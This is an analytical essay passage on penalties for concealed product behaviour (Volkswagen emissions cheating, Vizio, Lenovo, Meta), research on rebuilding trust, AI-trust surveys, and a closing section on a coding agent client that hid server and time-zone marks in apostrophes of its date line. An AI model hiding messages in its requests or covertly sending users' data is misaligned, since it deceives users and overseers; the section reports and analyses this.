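Volkswagen broke a law that bans a specific device and allows a penalty for each car. It also lied to the officials who enforce that law, which is a separate crime. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and served three years' probation under an independent monitor.

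Separate settlements required Volkswagen to buy back or repair the affected diesel cars, spend $2 billion on electric charging and other support for clean vehicles, and pay more than $2.9 billion into a fund for reducing diesel pollution. The FTC, which had sued over the "clean diesel" advertisements, reported in 2020 that buyers had received more than $9.5 billion. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion, Audi €800 million and Porsche €535 million.

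American courts sentenced the Volkswagen engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with American regulators for the company, to seven years. German courts took longer. In 2023 a Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million after he confessed. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and a former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, began in September 2024 but stopped within weeks because he was injured.

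None of the cases against Sears, Sony BMG, Lenovo, Carrier IQ, Vizio, Zoom or Avast led to a criminal conviction.

### The penalty per device

The payment per affected device varied widely. The Vizio row uses the FTC's figure of 11 million televisions sold since 2010, and the Lenovo row uses the 750,000 laptops reported in CyberScoop's *Lenovo settles FTC, state complaints on preinstalled invasive adware*.

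| Case | Who received the money | Calculation | Per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vizio, 2017 | FTC and New Jersey | $2.2 million ÷ 11 million televisions | $0.20 |
| Google, 2025 (under appeal) | Users | $425.7 million ÷ 98 million users | $4.34 |
| Lenovo, 2017 | 32 states | $3.5 million ÷ 750,000 laptops | $4.67 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | US government | $4.3 billion ÷ 585,000 cars | $7,350 |

The Google row shows damages, not a penalty. Fortune (2025) counted 98 million smartphones, while Bloomberg Law counted users. Many people owned more than one phone over the eight years, so the amount per device was probably lower. The Volkswagen row leaves out the buybacks, the pollution fund and the spending on clean vehicles.

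The gap remains even after adding what the owners received. Vizio later settled a class action for $17 million, or about a dollar for each of roughly 16 million televisions. Lenovo and Superfish together paid $8.3 million, or about ten dollars a laptop. Volkswagen's repayments average more than $16,000 a car.

Part of the explanation is that researchers could measure the harm from Volkswagen's cars. In 2015 Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution from 482,000 of the cars would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States and cost society $450 million. But that is only about $930 a car, roughly an eighth of the penalty per car. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a stolen viewing history. If the harm were ten dollars a television, Vizio would have paid only a fiftieth of it.

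The rule against defeat devices also mattered, because it allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 per car, but it doesn't fully explain how much Volkswagen paid. General Motors broke the same rule with about 470,000 Cadillacs and paid an $11 million fine in 1995, or about $23 a car. GM's engines exceeded emissions limits by less than Volkswagen's did, and unlike Volkswagen, GM had not spent a year misleading regulators.

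The Fiat Chrysler case gives a rough idea of how much lying to officials can add to a company's penalties. In 2019 the company agreed to civil penalties of $305 million over about 104,000 diesel vehicles, or $2,930 each, without admitting that it had cheated. In 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to mislead regulators and customers and agreed to pay about $300 million more, which roughly doubled the total. The rest of the difference from General Motors probably reflects a harsher attitude towards diesel makers after the Volkswagen scandal.

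Resale value helps explain the payments to owners. Volkswagen buyers had paid extra for a "clean" car and were left with one that was hard to sell, so a court could calculate their loss. A television with an undisclosed tracker still works and sells for the same price, so its owner has to argue that the tracking itself was an injury.

The choice of law probably had the largest effect on the size of penalties. Vizio and Meta both collected information that people had not knowingly agreed to share. Vizio paid regulators 20 cents a television under a law with almost no fines for a first offence, while Meta faces up to $5,000 per woman under a wiretap law. Period data is more sensitive than viewing history, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of up to 25,000 times.

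### Do penalties stop companies from doing it again?

Google, one of the largest technology companies, has faced repeated legal action over privacy. In 2011 it accepted a twenty-year FTC order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The next year it paid $22.5 million for breaking the order, because it had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies and had then worked around the browser's block. The period covered by the $425.7 million verdict began in July 2016, four years after that payment. To settle claims that it misled people about its browser's Incognito mode, Google deleted data but paid users nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*. Its $62 million settlement over location data went entirely to lawyers and outside organisations (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With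 No Class Payouts*).

The Cambridge Analytica scandal and the data collection through Flo suggest that the 2012 order had little effect on Meta. Both happened before the $5 billion penalty of July 2019, so they cannot show that the penalty failed. The hidden link between Android browsers and Meta's apps is better evidence about the penalty, because Meta was using it in 2024, five years after paying. In November 2026 a judge let four groups of Facebook users sue together over health data that Meta allegedly collected from healthcare websites (Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*).

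Engine makers have also faced repeated enforcement over emission controls. Volkswagen paid $120,000 in 1974, or about $4.80 a car, over undisclosed switches that reduced the emission controls on about 25,000 cars. Cummins was one of seven manufacturers that settled with the US government in 1998 over defeat devices in truck engines. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.675 billion over emission controls in pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2023.

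By contrast, the FTC has not publicly accused Sony BMG, Lenovo, Vizio, Zoom or Avast of breaking its orders. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because most of them had abandoned the disputed practice before the FTC acted. Google and Meta also run far more products under far closer scrutiny, so they would be caught more often even if they behaved no worse. Nobody can count the schemes that a company's lawyers stopped because of an earlier fine.

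The size of the penalties gives some reason to doubt that they deter companies. In 2025 Google's parent company took in more than $425.7 million every twelve hours. Walmart bought Vizio for $2.3 billion in 2024, largely for its advertising business. That business still depends on viewing data, though Vizio now asks for consent. A lawyer for New Mexico asked for a sum that would affect Meta's share price, but ABC News reported that the shares were trading 2 per cent higher after the $25 billion penalty was announced.

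The orders that ended a particular practice seem to have worked better than fines. Avast can no longer sell browsing data for advertising, however profitable that would be, and Vizio had to delete two years of viewing records.

### Enforcement in 2026

American enforcement has shifted from federal agencies towards the states and private plaintiffs. The FTC is still active, and in January 2026 it finalized a twenty-year order against General Motors for selling drivers' location and driving records without their informed consent, but the company paid no fine. The same month, the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems. That decision mainly helps people who modify cars, but it probably also makes criminal cases less likely against anyone except a manufacturer that lies to regulators.

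State attorneys general, by contrast, have become more ambitious. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay states $17.1 billion, according to The Straits Times, or $18 billion, according to ABC News. Most of the money was for claims about harm to teenagers' mental health, but The Straits Times reported that $459.2 million settled six states' claims over Cambridge Analytica. Given that settlement, Texas's suits against television makers and New Mexico's judgment, a company that conceals data collection now probably has more to fear from a single state than from the FTC.

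European regulators are enforcing the device rule more heavily than ever, but lawmakers are considering narrowing it. France's CNIL imposed about €487 million in fines in 2025, including €475 million against Google and the fashion retailer Shein in cases about cookies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the consent requirement for some uses it considers low-risk, such as security and a website's own visitor counts.

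## Did users leave, and did trust recover?

In 2016, the first full year after the scandal broke, Volkswagen sold a record 10.3 million vehicles and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. In the United States, sales of the Volkswagen brand fell by about 8 per cent. The brand could no longer sell diesels there. They had made up roughly a fifth of its American sales, so losing them could account for the whole drop.

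Totals like these do not isolate the effect of a scandal, because fuel prices, incomes and new models also change what people buy. Economists often address this problem with difference-in-differences. Suppose one brand's sales fall by 10 per cent while similar brands' sales fall by 4 per cent. The economist attributes the extra six points to whatever happened only to the first brand. This works if the brands' sales would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, which nobody can check directly. The method suits the Volkswagen scandal well because the news broke on a known day and concerned known models.

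### What car buyers did after Volkswagen

In *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market*, Ater and Yoseph found that after the Volkswagen emissions scandal, sales in Israel of used Volkswagens with the cheating software fell by 18 per cent and their resale price fell by 6 per cent. Most of the drop in sales was among private owners. Ater and Yoseph suggest that buyers were willing to pay less and also suspected anyone eager to sell of having a particularly bad car. According to *Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (2019), which uses online advertisements, owners offered more Volkswagen diesels for sale after the news and asked less for those most likely to have the software. If both findings hold generally, many owners wanted to sell but could not get a price they would accept.

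The manipulated cars had a real defect, so their prices reflect more than the damage to Volkswagen's name. Che, Katayama and Lee (2019), in *Willingness to Pay for Brand Reputation*, studied eBay auctions of Volkswagens without the defect. The first official announcement covered only diesels built from 2009 to 2015, but winning bids also fell by 14 per cent for older diesels and by 9 per cent for petrol cars. Oddly, these falls are larger than the one in Israel, where the cars were affected. Perhaps people who bid online for a car they haven't driven rely more on the maker's reputation.

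British buyers seem to have minded less. A year after the scandal, What Car?'s *VW, Seat, Skoda and Audi models retain resale values despite dieselgate scandal* reported that Volkswagen, Audi and Skoda models were still worth more than average after three years, and that 59 per cent of motorists surveyed were as likely as before to buy from the group. But the cars could have lost value and still stayed above average, and the other 41 per cent of motorists had changed their minds or were unsure.

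Other German carmakers also lost sales after the Volkswagen scandal. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared the American sales of these companies, chiefly BMW and Mercedes-Benz, with those of carmakers from other countries. They also built a demand model, which infers from prices and sales how much buyers value each kind of car. They estimate that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German cars by an average of $2,057, and that this cut the companies' annual sales by 34.6 per cent.

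The second number is hard to take literally. BMW and Mercedes-Benz together sold only about 5 per cent fewer cars in the United States in 2016 than in 2015. If the scandal cut their sales by a third, those sales would otherwise have grown by about 45 per cent in a year when the market barely moved. The estimate may leave out customers they gained from Volkswagen, but that would probably not explain the difference. An earlier version put the loss at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, or about a seventh of their sales if it covers one year. Those figures imply a price of roughly $50,000 a car, so a $2,057 fall in value is only about 4 per cent of the price. A third of customers would leave over that only if they switched brands very readily.

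The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. In the earlier version, most of the loss came from damage to German carmakers' shared reputation. A general move away from diesel added to the loss, and buyers who switched from Volkswagen to BMW or Mercedes-Benz offset part of it.

### Lenovo, Zoom and Windows 10

The software cases have no comparable body of research, and their sales figures are much cruder. In the first quarter of 2015, when news of Superfish broke, Lenovo shipped about 3 per cent more computers worldwide than a year earlier, while the whole market shrank by about 7 per cent, according to the research firm IDC. But Superfish was only on consumer laptops, and many of Lenovo's customers are businesses that buy other models. American shoppers could have avoided the brand for months without visibly changing the worldwide total.

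Zoom's reported number of customers with more than ten employees grew by 13 per cent in the quarter that ended about three weeks after Leitschuh revealed the hidden web server, and by 12 per cent in the next. The pandemic then raised daily participants in Zoom meetings from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. That April, New York City told its schools to stop using Zoom because of security and privacy problems. It allowed them back about a month later, after the company had made changes for schools. As a very large customer, the city could insist on changes in a way that a single family could not.

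Windows 10 ran on about 400 million devices in September 2016, shortly after the French regulator ordered Microsoft to change it, and on a billion by March 2020. Microsoft had given the upgrade away for a year and was ending support for older versions, so this growth is weak evidence of what people thought of the telemetry.

Facebook is a better test of whether people do what they say, because its user numbers can be compared with a survey. In 2018, a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, 26 per cent of American users told the Pew Research Center that they had deleted the Facebook app from their phones in the past year, and 42 per cent said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. But the number of people using Facebook daily in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million throughout the year. Some who deleted the app presumably used the website instead, most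 who took a break must have come back, and others may have exaggerated.

Share prices are a quicker but less direct measure. In 2006 Alessandro Acquisti and two colleagues studied dozens of announcements that companies had exposed personal data. The companies' shares fell by about 0.6 per cent on average relative to the market, and within days the loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. These cases mostly involved leaks and thefts, not concealment. Facebook's shares lost about 18 per cent in the ten days after the Cambridge Analytica story and recovered within two months. Volkswagen's fell by about a third in two days after its emissions scandal broke and took years to recover.

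But investors were forecasting fines and repair bills as well as lost customers. Volkswagen's share price fell much more steeply than Facebook's, but Volkswagen also faced a penalty for each affected car. The price movements are therefore better evidence of legal liability than of lost trust.

### Why people keep using products they distrust

Leaving a product is often difficult or expensive. Someone who dislikes Windows telemetry has to replace programs, move files and learn another system, and the buyer of a Lenovo laptop had already paid for it. Leaving was easier for American owners of Volkswagen diesels because the company paid for it. Under the settlements, they could sell the car back at its value before the scandal or keep it and have it repaired. In its final report on the scheme in 2020, the FTC said that more than 86 per cent of those who completed a claim had given up the car.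 The buyback was also a good price for a used diesel, so the figure doesn't measure distrust alone, but it suggests that low departure rates elsewhere partly reflect how hard it is to leave.

Users also seldom know of a better alternative. A viewer who replaced her Vizio television to protect her privacy might well have bought a Samsung or an LG, and Texas later sued both companies over the same practice. If she knew of no rival that behaved better, staying with Vizio was not irrational.

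The harm is also usually invisible. Few people can name anything bad that happened to them because a company knew what they watched. At worst, XCP's victims had a damaged computer, and most never noticed anything. People can sincerely disapprove of a practice and still find that changing their email address would affect their lives more.

Distrust may therefore influence people more if they have not yet started using a product, because they have no files to move or habits to break. Sales and usage totals don't count people who chose not to buy or sign up, so a company could lose many potential customers while its existing users stayed.

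### Promises and lies in a seven-round game

Market data show what people did after a scandal but not whether they trusted the company again. To study whether trust recovers, psychologists have deliberately broken it in experiments.

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play a game for money with an unseen partner. In every round the player received $6 and could either keep it or trust the partner by passing it on. If she passed it on, it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return.

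The partner did not exist. The experimenters had decided that he would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five, and they told the player his choice even if she had kept her money. The messages differed between players. Before each of the first two rounds, the partner falsely told half the players that he would return $12. Before the third round, some players received an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

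The table shows, in percentage points, how much each kind of message changed the probability that a player would pass the money. The last column is an estimate from a curve that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the earlier rounds.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, without earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
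| Apology, without earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

All the players had seen the partner behave equally badly, and in round 3 those who had heard lies trusted him no less than the others did. The two groups diverged as he began to behave well. Players who had heard no lies gradually trusted him again, and by the paper's estimate nearly nine in ten of them would eventually pass the money, compared with only about half of those who had heard lies.

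A promise made people return sooner but did not bring back more of them in the end, because their partner's conduct eventually persuaded those who had received no promise. After a lie, the promise had almost no effect at first, about 7 points in round 3 compared with 58 without a lie. The apology made no significant difference at any stage. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it included no explanation or offer to repay the money, so a better one might have worked.

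Lying also raised the partner's average takings by roughly four dollars a round in the first two rounds, but lowered them by about two dollars a round over the next four. The paper's text and its table give slightly different sums, but with either set, a real partner who lied would have been worse off by the seventh round. A company that expects to keep its customers for years should therefore avoid lying, even if it cares only about its own profit. A start-up like SunnComm, which had little reputation to lose, might decide differently.

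There are two reasons to expect trust to recover more slowly outside the laboratory. First, players kept seeing their partner's good behaviour even after they had stopped trusting him, which Schweitzer and colleagues point out favoured recovery. A customer who leaves sees nothing more of the company. Second, even a customer who stays may see no change in the software, a difficulty they did not consider. Players could see when their partner returned $9, but a programmer's screen looks the same after her coding agent stops uploading her files. She has to rely on the company's word, which is worth little after a lie, or on someone who can inspect the program.

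However, the players had no history with the partner and nothing else to gain from him. People have a reason to return to a useful product even if they don't trust its developer.

Other trust games have given less clear results on apologies. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) also separated apologies from promises, but found that an apology's effect depended on whether a promise came with it. In *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies* (Schniter, Sheremeta and colleagues, 2012), players wrote their own messages. Those who had broken a promise tended to apologise and offer a more generous split in the next game, and on average it paid to trust them and the other players. Real-life apologies usually come with some such offer, so the bare apology in the 2006 experiment may be unusually weak.

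### Mistakes and dishonesty

Customers may conclude that a company is incompetent or that it is dishonest, and the two problems need different remedies. Customers trust a company's competence when they believe it has the skills for the job, and its integrity when they believe it keeps to principles they find acceptable.

People weigh evidence about ability and honesty differently. A single excellent performance suggests real ability, because an incompetent person could not have managed it, while a single poor one may just be a bad day. When people judge honesty, they give more weight to a bad act than to a good one. Dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, so one honest act proves little, but most people think only a dishonest person would embezzle money even once.

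Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, reasoned that an apology should help restore trust after a mistake, because people readily believe that someone can learn. After dishonesty it should backfire, because it confirms that the person was dishonest. They showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant whose former employer said she had filed a false tax return. She had allegedly done so because she didn't know the rules in some versions, and on purpose in others. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

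As predicted, students judged the job candidate's integrity more favourably if she apologised for ignorance or denied dishonesty than if she denied ignorance or apologised for dishonesty. Matching the answer to the accusation changed what students believed about her more than what they were prepared to do. It explained roughly a fifth of the variation in how honest they thought she was, but only about 4 per cent of the variation in whether they would hire her. It had no significant effect on their general willingness to take a risk on her.

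A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. Students generally trusted her less if they learned that her denial was a lie than if she had apologised. But when she was accused of deliberate dishonesty and found guilty, she scored almost as well on most measures if she had denied it as if she had confessed. Kim and colleagues call this an irrational reward for lying and suggest that managers deliberately give more credit for honesty. Neither a denial nor an apology restored trust to its original level.

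This seems to conflict with the trust game, in which lies did lasting damage. The difference may be that the players had lost money by believing a lie, while the students were judging a stranger who had never harmed them. Sony BMG's customers were more like the players, since they had installed the software after reading in the licence that no information would be collected, while people who only read about the case were more like the students.

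Later studies have partly confirmed the finding. Fuoli and colleagues tested it on companies and also found that denial restored more trust than apology after deliberate wrongdoing, contrary to the usual advice of crisis communication experts. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (2017), an experiment with 368 people, compares an apology with an excuse and with a refusal to accept blame. The apology helped restore trust because people found it more credible, but it also reduced trust because it made the offender seem more responsible. Which effect is stronger may depend on the wording and on how much the audience already knows. None of these studies followed people for months or measured what they bought, so they are weak evidence for advising a company whose code outsiders can read.

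Kim and colleagues also note that the false tax return was the same in every version of the interview, and only the explanation for it differed. Concealed software behaviour is often just as open to interpretation. HTC's forgotten logging code looks like incompetence, while Volkswagen's steering check plainly does not. Lenovo installed Superfish on purpose but may not have understood the danger. Any company in that position has a reason to call the episode a mistake, since people forgive mistakes more easily.

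AI agents add to this ambiguity because they do make strange mistakes. When Muse suggested a price below its user's minimum, Meta called it an error, and that was almost certainly true. But a company that had instructed its agent to close sales quickly could give the same explanation. Users could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate, so some would probably forgive an intentional policy and others would blame the company for a real malfunction.

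### Trust in AI companies

Americans' use of AI has grown quickly, but they are no more confident in the companies that make it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Fifty-nine per cent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Only 8 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, also unchanged. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots rose from 33 to 49 per cent. The true growth was probably larger, because Pew changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do, which leaves out people who tried one and stopped.

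Since 59 per cent of adults distrust chatbot makers and 49 per cent use chatbots, at least 8 per cent of adults, or about one chatbot user in six, must do both. If distrust had no influence on use, the overlap would be about 29 per cent of adults. The actual figure lies somewhere between these and is unlikely to be near the minimum, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

Users also share sensitive matters with chatbots. In the same survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, yet 42 per cent of chatbot users had asked for medical advice and 20 per cent for emotional support. That summer, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) similarly found that Americans disliked AI companies and their leaders, but that many regularly used AI, including for questions about health and household budgets.

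Among the 51 per cent who did not use chatbots, 54 per cent gave concern about their personal information as a major reason. That is more than a quarter of all adults, and it fits the idea that distrust does more to keep people from starting than to make them stop. But more of them, 60 per cent, weren't interested, and some people who didn't want to use chatbots anyway may have cited privacy because it is a respectable reason.

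Other polls broadly agree but differ in the details. In June 2026 ABC News reported a CNN poll in which 69 per cent of respondents trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots had risen from 6 to 11 per cent in two years, while Pew found it was 24 per cent. The two surveys probably asked about different kinds of use, and a gap that wide is a reason not to compare numbers from different pollsters.

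Opinion can also shift within weeks. In early October 2026, 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). A month earlier, the figures were 42 and 51 per cent. Part of that change may be due to chance. If a scandal had broken between the two polls, an analyst might have wrongly credited it with the improvement.

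Programmers are especially relevant here because they give coding agents access to their files. In 2025 the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveyed about 49,000 developers. Eighty-four per cent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year before. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output rose from 31 to 46 per cent, while 33 per cent trusted it in 2025.

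That question was about competence. Developers already read and test code as part of their job, so they can distrust a tool's accuracy and still save time with it. But reviewing the code does not protect them from a tool that secretly uploads their repositories. In the same survey, developers ranked security or privacy concerns as the leading reason to reject a technology, ahead of price. This is what they said they would do, and Facebook's users showed that what people do can differ greatly from what they say.

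None of these surveys isolates the effect of an AI company's concealment. They have no comparison group, and most cover AI companies in general, so they might miss a fall in trust in one company. Growing awareness of chatbots must also have brought in some of the new users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 to 44 per cent between the two surveys.

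### Would one company's concealment hurt its rivals?

The losses at BMW and Mercedes-Benz suggest that one company's scandal could hurt its rivals. Rivals gain if customers think only that company cheated and switch to them, but lose if customers think the whole group cheats and avoid it.

German carmakers had benefited for decades from a shared reputation for engineering. Dimitrije Ruzic, who co-wrote the study of their American sales, warned in INSEAD Knowledge that the longer a company has shared a reputation, the more it needs a plan for when things go wrong. AI companies have shared theirs for only a few years, but most people don't seem to distinguish them much, even though some advertise their differences over safety and privacy. When Pew asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent of adults mentioned chatbots and 1 per cent mentioned technology companies. Forty-four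 per cent used ChatGPT, 24 per cent used Gemini and 6 per cent used Claude. If there were a scandal at a company whose products most people have never used, they would probably see it as a story about AI in general.

AI developers' practices are also similar. If one company's agent turned out to be copying private files, users could reasonably suspect other companies' agents, which have the same access and run on servers that outsiders can't examine. Some Volkswagen customers apparently suspected BMW too, though they had less reason to.

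However, switching chatbots is much easier than switching cars. In Pew's survey, 49 per cent of adults used at least one of seven chatbots, and the shares using each add up to 116 per cent, so the average user had roughly two and could drop one the same day. Robb tried a competitor's agent after the stranger's visit. Programmers are even better placed to switch, because many follow technical news closely enough to know which company did what, and their files stay where they are when they change coding agents.

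If one AI company were caught concealing something, its rivals would therefore probably gain users among programmers but find it harder to attract people who haven't yet started using AI. The effect on ordinary users is harder to guess. They can switch easily, but they would need to believe that another company was more honest, and most Americans have little confidence in any AI company.

The first part of this prediction should be testable. Some coding agents have public daily download counts, so an economist could compare an exposed product's downloads with its competitors' before and after the news, much as Che and colleagues did with cars on eBay. But automated systems make many of the downloads, and a programmer who stops using an agent doesn't lower the count until she would next have updated it. The agents' developers have more accurate records of daily active users but rarely publish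 them.

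## What did AI coding agents send without saying so?

A coding agent usually has to send some of its user's code to its maker, because the model runs on the maker's servers. Suppose a programmer asks why a login test fails. The client sends her question, the model requests the test and the login code, and the client reads both files and sends their text. The model also needs some facts about its environment, such as the date and the operating system, and the server needs an account name or key for billing.

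A coding agent doesn't need the other 900 files in a developer's project to explain one failing test, and it doesn't need to report which country her computer's clock is set to. As a rough rule, data is unnecessary if the agent would do the job equally well without it. Two cases from the summer of 2026 came close to being experiments on this question, because Anthropic and SpaceXAI each switched off the disputed part of their coding agent within days of its discovery and kept the rest of the product running.

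Files the agent opens are harder to classify, because the model often chooses them. The programmer who asked about her login test may not expect the agent to open a settings file that contains the database password. Once it does, the password goes to the server with everything else unless the client removes it first.

### The apostrophe in "Today's"

Every request from Claude Code includes background text for the model that the user does not normally see. One line gives the date, for example "Today's date is 2026-06-30." From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, the client could change the punctuation of that line to report what kind of server the request was going through. The technique of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, reconstructed the code from version 2.1.196. It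 worked in four steps:

1. The client read a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which tells it which server to use. If the setting was empty or named Anthropic's own server, the client wrote the date normally and checked nothing else.
2. If the setting named another server, the client compared the address with a list of domains. It also searched the address for eleven keywords, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", most of them names of Chinese AI companies or their services.
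3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China.
4. It picked one of four nearly identical apostrophes to show the result of step 2. If the time zone was Chinese, it also replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes.

Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries in the domain list and reproduced the function's output for some sample addresses:

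| Server address | Time zone | What matched | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | Berlin | Nothing checked | Ordinary apostrophe | 2026-06-30 |
| proxyai.com | Berlin | Domain list | Right single quotation mark | 2026-06-30 |
| api.deepseek.com | Berlin | Keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe | 2026-06-30 |
| deepseek.cn | Shanghai | Domain list, keyword and time zone | Modifier letter prime | 2026/06/30 |

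The first entry in the list was "cn", so any address under China's national domain matched. The rest included large Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, and services with names like claude-opus.top that appeared to resell or forward access to Claude. The client stored both lists in scrambled form. Anyone who read the code could unscramble them, because every character had been altered using the same number, 91, but searching the program for "baidu" would have found nothing.

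Most users sent no mark because they never changed the server setting. Someone in Shanghai who used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to reach Anthropic's own server would also have sent an ordinary sentence, because the code stopped at the first step. A programmer in Berlin whose employer sends all its AI traffic through a company gateway would have gone through the remaining checks, but her sentence would also have been ordinary unless the gateway's address matched a list. The mark appeared only for people who used a different server and also matched a domain, a keyword or a Chinese time zone.

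Some of those people may still have had innocent reasons. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself documents the server setting as a way for companies to manage budgets, log-ins and audits. Thereallo thought the feature mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual set-ups, because a serious adversary could simply rename the server, change the time zone or alter the program.

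Four apostrophe characters and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. That is enough to sort requests into groups but not to identify a person. However, the code that thereallo published shows that the same block of background text could also include the user's email address in plain English, so a marked date could arrive with the sender's email address.

Neither programmer recorded a marked request on its way to Anthropic. Thereallo's computer had settings that produced the normal sentence, and Schmalbach inspected the code without capturing live traffic. He noted that a gateway's operator could also see the mark, and that Anthropic would receive it only if the gateway forwarded it. The code shows what the client wrote, but not whether Anthropic's servers stored the result or whether a match affected the account.

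It is also unclear whether users could opt out of the marking. Claude Code has a documented switch for turning off telemetry, but the published function does not check it, so Penligent warned administrators not to assume that the switch had stopped the marking.

### Resellers and distillation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, soon wrote on X that the mark was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). Schmalbach found the function in version 2.1.91 but not in 2.1.90, so it reached the public at the beginning of April. Shihipar may have been counting from when the team began work on it. Either date is too early for the US government's June restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models to have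 prompted the experiment, a possibility raised in Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026).

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer can use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that someone else spent a lot of money to create. Distillation isn't illegal, and leading American companies do it. But Belanger (2026) explains in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* that sending Claude millions of questions to improve a rival model breaks Anthropic's terms of use.

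In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it told a US Senate committee that people affiliated with Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run a larger campaign. *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (The Next Web, 2026) puts that campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts since April. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or fewer than 20 a day if spread evenly over two months, which any busy programmer might reach. Such an account would not stand out by volume, so Anthropic had a good reason to want another sign that accounts belonged together, such as a shared gateway.

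Anthropic does rely on signs of this kind. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says the company traced one campaign to MiniMax partly through "request metadata", meaning information about the requests rather than their contents. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

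Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chinese AI companies and ordinary programmers get around this by buying from commercial proxy services. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. Belanger cites Washington Post reporting that resellers sold subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12. A gateway on Anthropic's list might therefore have been serving a laboratory that wanted to copy Claude, a student who wanted a discount, or both, and Anthropic could not tell which from the mark.

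The Next Web wrote on 3 July that Alibaba had denied the accusation, but Belanger wrote three days later that the company had not commented. Some evidence of distillation comes from outside Anthropic. In February, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found substantial signs of it in most of the Chinese models they tested. One Qwen model sometimes identified itself as Claude. This evidence makes Anthropic's motive credible, but it does not establish who operated the 25,000 accounts.

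The check's purpose may also explain why Anthropic disguised it. A reseller who knew about the check could have defeated it by moving to a new web address, so it was useful only while it stayed secret. This reliance on secrecy made it a weak defence. An organisation able to run thousands of false accounts could probably afford to hire someone to read the client's code, and outsiders discovered the check that way after only about three months. Penligent thought Anthropic could reasonably keep the fraud checks on its own servers confidential, because customers expect an online service to have them. Penligent did not extend that reasoning to making software on a customer's computer hide a signal in its own requests.

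Thereallo suggested that the client could collect the same information more openly by sending it in a named field, which Anthropic could describe in its documentation and announce in its release notes. A company's administrators could then have used their gateway to see what the client was sending. The drawback is that resellers would also have learned about the field from the documentation.

### A removal without a release note

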